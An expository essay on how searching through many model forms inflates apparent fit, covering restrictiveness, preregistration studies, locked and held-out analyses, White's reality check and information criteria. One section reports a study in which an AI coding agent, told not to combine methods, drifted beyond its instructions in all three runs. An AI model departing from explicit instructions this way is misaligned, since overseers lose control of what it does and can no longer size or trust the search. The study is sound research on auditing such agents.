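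Ellis and Neff (2026), in *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness*, connect it to a measure that does depend on sample size. Rademacher complexity describes how well a model can fit coin tosses. Give each of n observations a random outcome σᵢ of 1 or −1, find the curve in the model that matches them best, and repeat this many times:

Rademacher complexity = average of the highest possible (1/n) Σ σᵢf(xᵢ)

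Rademacher complexity measures how closely a model can match random coin tosses. A model that can match any sequence of tosses scores 1. Computer scientists use the measure to put an upper limit on how far error on new data can exceed error on the data used for fitting. Ellis and Neff prove that it is a special case of the calculation behind restrictiveness. If the made-up data are coin tosses and the distance is 1 minus the average product of prediction and outcome, Rademacher complexity equals 1 minus the average distance.

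This special case can make very different theories look equally restrictive. As the sample grows, the complexity of a yes-or-no model falls to zero if, beyond some sample size, the model can never match every possible sequence. Many models meet that condition, including expected utility theory and a looser theory that also allows people to avoid bets with unknown odds. Both therefore seem completely restrictive when judged by their ability to fit endless coin tosses.

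Fudenberg, Gao and You attribute this result to the measure of distance, while Ellis and Neff attribute it to the coin tosses and show that data sets drawn from the looser theory would separate the two. Ellis and Neff also prove that a version of restrictiveness can still limit overfitting when the eligible data are more realistic. Their proof requires, among other things, that the model's predictions and the eligible patterns never fall as one of the predictors rises.

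In one of their examples, an imaginary person chooses between a sure payment of c dollars and a 50% chance of 3c. The person gambles when c is below $1 and takes the sure payment otherwise. The model can only predict the same choice at every stake, so if stakes above and below $1 are equally common, it is wrong half the time. But in a sample of forty choices, one of the two possible predictions will usually do better by luck. The better one is wrong about 43.7% of the time in the sample on average, so the model looks 6.3 percentage points more accurate than it is. Ellis and Neff's limit for this case is also 6.3 points.

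None of these calculations accounts for a search through several models. Fudenberg, Gao and You argue that researchers need to measure restrictiveness more than ever because AI tools make it easy to estimate vast numbers of models, but the restrictiveness of the selected model is calculated without regard to the others that were tried.

The solution is to treat everything the forecaster was willing to try as one large model. If the supplier adds to the straight line one term chosen in advance, the equation has three parameters and a restrictiveness of 37/39, or 0.95. If the supplier instead adds the best of 20 unrelated terms, the search fits about as much noise as adding 4.9 parameters would, and the restrictiveness of the whole procedure is about 0.85. Readers can calculate the lower figure only if the supplier lists all 20 terms.

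## Fixing the form in advance, holding data back and charging for search

A forecaster can guard against searching until a form fits by writing down the functional form before seeing the data, keeping some data out of the search to test the chosen form, or applying a penalty that grows with the size of the search. None of these safeguards requires anyone to judge the forecaster's reasons for choosing the form.

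### Writing the form down first

If the gas supplier commits to a straight line before looking at the forty days, there is no search to correct for, so the rule σ²p/n gives the right variance. Researchers make such commitments by preregistering a study, which means posting a dated public description of it. The American Economic Association's registry requires only a bare outline, and researchers choose whether to add a pre-analysis plan, which sets out their hypotheses and how they will test them.

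In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomized trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. The researchers running the trials had registered 83 of them before they ended, but only 29 before they began, and 44 of those 83 had a pre-analysis plan.

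Brodeur and colleagues looked for a surplus of results that only just reached significance, a sign that researchers or journals favoured such results. Preregistration alone made no detectable difference. Among results close to the 5% threshold, the share that reached significance was about 2 percentage points lower in preregistered trials than in others, a difference well within sampling error. They estimated that a significant result was 1.65 times as likely to be published as an insignificant one if the trial was preregistered, and 1.67 times as likely if it was not.

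Plans looked more useful. Among preregistered trials, the share of near-threshold results that passed was about 10 percentage points lower with a plan than without one, and the publication ratio was 1.38 instead of 2.09. But the share passing at the 10% threshold showed no such difference, and trials with a plan did not do significantly better than unregistered trials. Researchers who write plans may also differ from those who don't. Brodeur and colleagues call this comparison exploratory because it was not in the plan for their own preregistered study.

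Registration had a weak effect partly because many registrations ruled out little. About a third of the estimates in preregistered articles concerned outcomes that were not in the registration, and some registrations listed an outcome as broad as "health outcomes". The supplier would make the same mistake by registering only that demand falls as the weather warms, because that allows a line, a logistic curve and many other forms. In a useful plan, the supplier specifies the equation, the predictors and the period, and what it will do if the form fits badly.

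Even a detailed plan gives little protection if its author has already seen the data. *Screening p-Hackers* (2021) points out that most empirical work in economics uses existing records, which researchers may have studied before registering a plan. The supplier has the same problem, since its staff remember last winter. The supplier can still commit to a form now and test it on next winter's data, but a forecaster of annual economic growth would have to wait decades for forty new observations.

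When a study uses a language model to label text, a researcher can reword the prompt until the model gives the desired answer. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers fix the whole procedure in advance and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, since nobody could have tuned the prompt for that model.

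To test the idea, they asked models which of a set of scientific reviews from 2020 were written by AI. They assumed none were, so they counted it as a false result if a procedure labelled 3% or more as AI-written. In 73.9% of cases, a procedure that gave a false result with one model did not give one with the next. In the other quarter, the false result recurred, so a new model is a weaker test than new measurements would be.

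### Locking each analysis before its data arrive

An analyst who commits to a method in advance can still learn from the data. If observations arrive in batches, the analyst can fix the analysis of each batch before seeing it, then use that batch to improve the analysis of the next.

*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule with eleven language models analyzing randomized experiments. An analyst can use earlier records to predict each person's outcome, then subtract the prediction from the actual outcome. This makes the estimated effect less noisy without biasing it, but the analyst has to search for good predictors.

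The researchers built experiments from real databases of classified advertisements, Formula 1 results, Amazon products and beer ratings. They assigned an imaginary treatment at random, so its true effect was zero. Each model analyzed 240 experiments. It had ten rounds to improve each analysis, with the estimated effect and p-value shown every time, and then reported to a product team whether the effect was significant.

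When the models searched on the complete data, they reported a false effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, depending on the model. When they had to fix the analysis of each batch before its data arrived, the range was 5.4% to 7.9%. The drop was due to the timing of the analyses rather than their quality. When He and colleagues applied all the analyses from the runs with analyses fixed in advance to the complete data and reported the most significant result, the rate rose again to between 8.8% and 12.1%.

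He and colleagues say the search doubles the false positive rate, measured against the 5% expected from a 5% test. A fairer baseline is each model's first analysis, which it chose before it had access to any outcomes. Those analyses gave false positives in 7.5% of experiments, compared with 11.1% after a search on the complete data and 6.8% with locking. Against that baseline, searching raised the rate by about half, and locking removed the increase.

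The 7.5% may be partly due to chance. With 240 experiments, a true rate of 5% would produce a figure at least that high about 6% of the time, and if all eleven models analyzed the same random assignments, averaging over the models would not remove this chance error. In a check with 2,000 new assignments, the locked method's 95% intervals missed the true effect about 5% of the time, which is the expected rate.

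Locking also wastes less data than setting some aside. When He and colleagues used three of the ten batches only for searching, the intervals were 2% to 7% wider than with no adjustment. A fuller version of the locked method, which used every batch for the estimate, gave intervals 13% to 17% narrower than with no adjustment.

The proof that locking avoids bias relies on random assignment, which a forecaster doesn't have. But a forecaster can still fix the form before seeing each result. The supplier could choose a form using data from the first twenty days, forecast day 21, look at the result, revise the form if it wants to, and then forecast day 22. The average error of these forecasts fairly measures how well the supplier has forecast, however much it searched between days, but it isn't a fair test of the final equation, which the supplier may have adopted only the day before.

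### Holding data back from an AI search

The most familiar safeguard is to test the winner of a search only once, on data held back from the search. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, used such a holdout to check an AI agent that had searched through hundreds of forecasting methods.

The task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into one. The simple average of such forecasts is hard to beat, because estimating a separate weight for each forecaster adds a lot of variance. In 2019, Diebold and Shin proposed a method that drops some forecasters and shrinks the weights of the rest towards equality. The method has two settings. With the best settings chosen in hindsight, its error was 7% lower than the simple average's, but nobody had found a good rule for choosing them in advance. Shin asked the agent, Claude Code, to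 find one.

The agent worked with four files: written instructions, a script containing the forecasting method, an evaluator that scored the script, and a log. The instructions allowed it to edit only the script. It repeated these steps:

1. Read the log and change the script.
2. Run the evaluator, which gave the script only past data for each of 65 forecast dates from 2000 to 2016 and returned the root mean squared error.
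3. Record the change and its score in the log.
4. Keep the change if the error fell, and otherwise restore the previous script.

Shin ran the search three times from the same starting point, for a total of 661 experiments. The agent kept 149 of the changes. Shin assembled the holdout, which covered the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025, only after the searches ended. The table gives each method's error as a multiple of the simple average's error in the same period.

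| Method | Search sample | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 method, best settings in hindsight | 0.930 | 0.995 | 0.960 |
| Best average of up to six forecasters | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 |
| Run 1 (232 experiments) | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 (228 experiments) | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 (201 experiments) | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

All three runs did worse on the holdout than in the search sample. Run 3 had looked better than Run 1 during the search but did worse than the simple average on the holdout. The evaluator had tested every script on dates after the data used to fit it, so each score was an unbiased estimate of that script's out-of-sample error. But the winner's score was no longer unbiased once the agent had used about 200 such scores to choose it.

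The holdout is too short to settle which runs succeeded. Run 2's advantage over the simple average had a p-value of 0.127, and correcting for its being the best of three runs would raise that to about 0.33 if the runs were independent. The pandemic also dominates the results, since the four quarters of 2020 account for 87% of the simple average's total squared error. When Shin rebuilt the data from newly downloaded figures, Run 3's ratio on the full holdout fell from 1.089 to 0.962, while the results for Runs 1 and 2 hardly changed. Without 2020, Run 3's ratio was still 1.205.

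Run 2 got most of its advantage from one step, which adjusts each forecast by 80% of the latest error. Without that step, Run 2's ratio on the holdout was 0.990. Shin thinks the step corrects a tendency for forecasts to miss in the same direction for several quarters. But the step requires the previous quarter's growth, and his data contain later versions of the growth figures than forecasters had at the time.

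### How the agent drifted

Shin told the agent "Do not try to combine with other methods". Shin also told it to try combining near-misses or "more radical approaches" if it ran out of ideas. In all three runs, the agent began with ways of choosing the two settings and moved on to other methods when progress slowed.

In run 1, the agent ended up weighting forecasters partly by their errors in the two most recent quarters, raised to the power of −14. A forecaster whose recent error was 10% smaller than another's therefore got more than four times the weight, other things being equal. The agent chose 14 after trying powers from 2 to 20. In run 2, the agent stopped tuning the 2019 method and ranked the forecasters instead. In run 3, the agent stayed closest to the instructions, but eventually gave a 30% weight to a forecast from a different method.

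The evaluator could control which data the script received, but no program could check whether a script still counted as the 2019 method. Shin therefore uses the log to identify when a search leaves the intended class of models. In Run 3, for example, mixing in the second method lowered the error in the search sample, but earlier versions without it had holdout ratios of 1.005 and 1.020, better than the final version's 1.089.

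Three runs with such noisy results do not show that drifting from the instructions makes forecasts worse, and the run that followed the instructions most closely did worst. But drift makes it harder to tell how large the search was. A supplier choosing among 20 listed terms can count them, whereas an agent that writes its own code is choosing among all the programs it could have written, and the log lists only the ones it ran.

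### Why a holdout wears out

A holdout works because its data had no influence on the choice of form. Suppose the supplier tests a form on ten held-back days, dislikes the result, changes the form and tests it again. The ten days are now part of the search sample, and after 20 unrelated useless forms, a false success is as likely as in an open search. Under Shin's rule, the agent never scores the holdout, and the researcher scores it only once, after the search has ended.

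An AI agent can spoil a holdout without opening the file of held-back data. Shin's held-back figures were public, so an agent with internet access could have downloaded them. He recommends cutting off that access, but the model may also have learned about the held-back years in training. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model whose training text probably described the collapse and rebound of 2020 and how forecasters coped with them. This could affect the agent's choices even if it remembered no figures. For example, if the training text said that forecasters kept missing in the same direction, the agent might try a correction for recent errors sooner.

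Economists have the same problem, since anyone designing a method today knows what happened in 2020. Only future data are sure to be new to both the model and the economist, and another 36 quarters would take nine years to collect.

### Testing the winner against the whole search

A forecaster who cannot spare or wait for new data can instead work out how good the winner of a search of that size would look by luck. The simple arithmetic for this assumes that the candidates are unrelated, but forms tried on the same data usually overlap. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, removes that assumption by resampling the forecast errors. His test asks whether the best form in a search really beats a benchmark, such as the historical average:

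1. For every period, subtract each form's squared forecast error from the benchmark's, and average the differences for each form. The form with the highest average is the apparent winner.
2. Create an artificial record by drawing periods at random, with repeats allowed. If neighbouring periods are related, draw runs of consecutive periods. Use the same periods for every form.
3. Calculate each form's average advantage in the artificial record, and subtract its advantage in the real one. The remainder is luck, because the subtraction makes every form equal to the benchmark on average.
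4. Write down the largest remainder among all the forms, and repeat steps 2 to 4 some 500 or 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which this number exceeds the winner's real advantage.

Chance affects two nearly identical forms almost equally in every artificial record, so trying both hardly raises the largest remainder. The test therefore allows for overlap between forms without anyone measuring it.

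White applied the test to daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. He took 29 indicators that traders calculate from past prices and tried every combination of three, which made 3,654 models. The best one correctly predicted whether the market would rise or fall on 54.7% of 758 days, compared with 50.8% for a benchmark based on the average past return. The p-value would have been 0.0036 if White had tested only that model, but it was 0.204 after accounting for the whole search.

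The number of forms tried is a poor guide to how much to discount the best one. If White's 3,654 models had been independent, at least one would almost certainly have matched the best model's p-value of 0.0036 by chance. The corrected p-value was 0.204, which is what about 63 independent models would give. When White judged the models by squared error instead, the correction raised the p-value from 0.107 to 0.367, equivalent to only about four independent models.

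Several researchers can share the test. Each needs only the best advantage so far, the largest remainder so far from each repetition, and the rule for drawing the artificial records. They can then add new models without knowing which ones the others tried. White suggested that people who study the same price history could use this method to track their search jointly.

The test gives a p-value that is too low if the supplier's account leaves out forms that did badly in a quick plot or that a colleague tried last year. Searches by agents are also harder to correct for. Shin's agent chose each new script after seeing the earlier scores, so with different data it would have written different scripts, and resampling the errors of the 661 scripts in the log would leave those out. Shin says his protocol does not replace a formal correction of this kind, which he did not attempt.

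A low p-value shows that the best form beats the benchmark, but not that the form is correct or that it will keep its full advantage.

### Charging for parameters

The usual way to compare forms without a holdout is an information criterion, a score that combines the fit with a penalty for complexity. Lower scores are better. The two best known are

AIC = −2 log L + 2p

BIC = −2 log L + p log n

where L is the likelihood, the probability (or probability density) that the fitted model gives to the observed data. With normal noise of known variance, −2 log L is the sum of squared gaps divided by σ², plus a constant. Multiplying AIC by σ²/n then gives the in-sample error plus 2σ²p/n, apart from the constant. That is exactly the expected gap between in-sample error and error on new days at the same temperatures, so AIC corrects fully for overfitting when the forecaster chose the form in advance.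 As *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression* (2026) notes, BIC has the larger penalty whenever there are more than about seven observations.

Neither penalty depends on how many forms the forecaster tried. With σ² known, AIC accepts an extra term if its squared t statistic is above 2, and BIC does if it is above log n, which is 3.7 for forty days. A single useless term passes 16% of the time under AIC and 5.5% of the time under BIC. If the supplier tries 20 unrelated useless terms, the chance that at least one passes is 97% under AIC and 68% under BIC. The supplier would then report the winning equation with a penalty for three parameters, as if it had been the only candidate.

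*Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression* (2026) also objects that the usual justification for BIC as a way of identifying the right model applies most naturally when the true form is among the candidates. In a search through formulas, most candidates are only approximations, and the true form may be missing.

### Charging for the formula

A criterion called minimum description length also includes a penalty for the formula itself. Imagine sending the forty days of demand to someone who already has the temperatures. The supplier could send every figure in full, or it could send a formula, its parameters and the gaps between the curve and the data. A good formula makes the gaps small and therefore cheap to send, but a long formula takes up space of its own. As *Are you sure?* (2026) explains, the best model is the one with the shortest total message:

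description length = length of the model + length of the data given the model

The second part is −log L. Both parts are in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms, so the forecaster can add them without choosing a weight.

Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, use this criterion to search for formulas. They object that AIC and BIC penalize parameters but not the structure of the formula, so cos(*at*) gets the same penalty as *at*. They measure a model's length as the length of its formula plus the length of its parameters. A formula with k symbols, of which u are different, takes k log u nats. A parameter takes more nats if the data determine it more precisely, because it needs more digits. Reducing its standard error tenfold adds log 10, or 2.3 nats.

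Symbolic regression methods search for a formula as well as its parameters. Most start with random formulas and keep modifying the best ones, so they can miss a good formula, and nobody knows how likely that is. Bartlett and colleagues instead generate every formula up to a certain length from a chosen list of symbols, remove duplicates that describe the same curve, fit the rest, and rank them by description length. This makes the search finite and repeatable.

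The supplier's two main candidates show how the criteria differ. Counting all constants as one symbol, the straight line a + bt has five symbols, four of them different, so it takes 5 log 4 = 6.9 nats to encode. The logistic curve has 12 symbols, six of them different, and takes 12 log 6 = 21.5 nats. The table shows how much better the logistic curve has to fit the forty days before it scores better than the line on each criterion, with σ² = 1. The last column shows how wrong the line has to be for that to happen in an average sample.

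| Criterion | Required fall in the sum of squared gaps | Average squared bias of the line |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 4 | 0.05 |
| BIC | 7.4 | 0.13 |
| Description length, formula part only | 29 | 0.68 |

If the supplier considered only these two forms, AIC would have the right threshold for forecasting. The logistic curve's two extra parameters add about 0.05 to the variance, so it forecasts better once the line's average squared bias exceeds that. Choosing by description length would keep the line long after the logistic curve had begun to forecast better.

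But if the supplier found the logistic curve by searching through formulas, the higher penalty is about right. The symbols used earlier (temperature, a constant, three functions and four operations) can form 1,282 formulas with five symbols and 1.4 billion with 12. The natural logarithms of these numbers, 7.2 and 21.1, are very close to the penalties for the line and the logistic curve. The amount of noise a search can fit grows with the logarithm of the number of formulas searched, so a formula's penalty roughly offsets the fit that a search through all formulas of its length would gain by chance.

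*(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) reviews three uses of the method in astrophysics: how fast the universe has expanded, how gravity behaves in galaxies, and the energy of the field thought to have driven the universe's earliest expansion. In each case, the search found many formulas that scored better than the standard ones. That is not enough reason to replace the standard formulas, because the score covers one set of data and gives a formula no credit for following from a theory that has succeeded elsewhere. The data also have not singled out any one of the better-scoring formulas, and their predictions may differ when extrapolated beyond the data.

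A forecaster can account for a theory by changing the penalty. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) shows that the length of a formula in the best code equals −log of its prior probability, meaning how plausible it was before anyone saw the data. A length of 21.5 nats gives the logistic curve a prior probability of about one in two billion. A supplier who knows that boilers have a maximum output might have given it a probability of 20%, which reduces the length to 1.6 nats. If the line had the same probability, the formula penalties would cancel in the comparison, leaving only the penalties for the parameters.

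A supplier who has already seen the data flatten out can easily decide that a logistic curve was always plausible and give it a high prior probability, so the justification again comes after the fit. The supplier can also reduce the penalty by adding a single symbol for a logistic curve, which shortens the formula from 12 symbols to a handful. The penalty is meaningful only if the supplier fixed the symbols and the prior probabilities before looking at the data.
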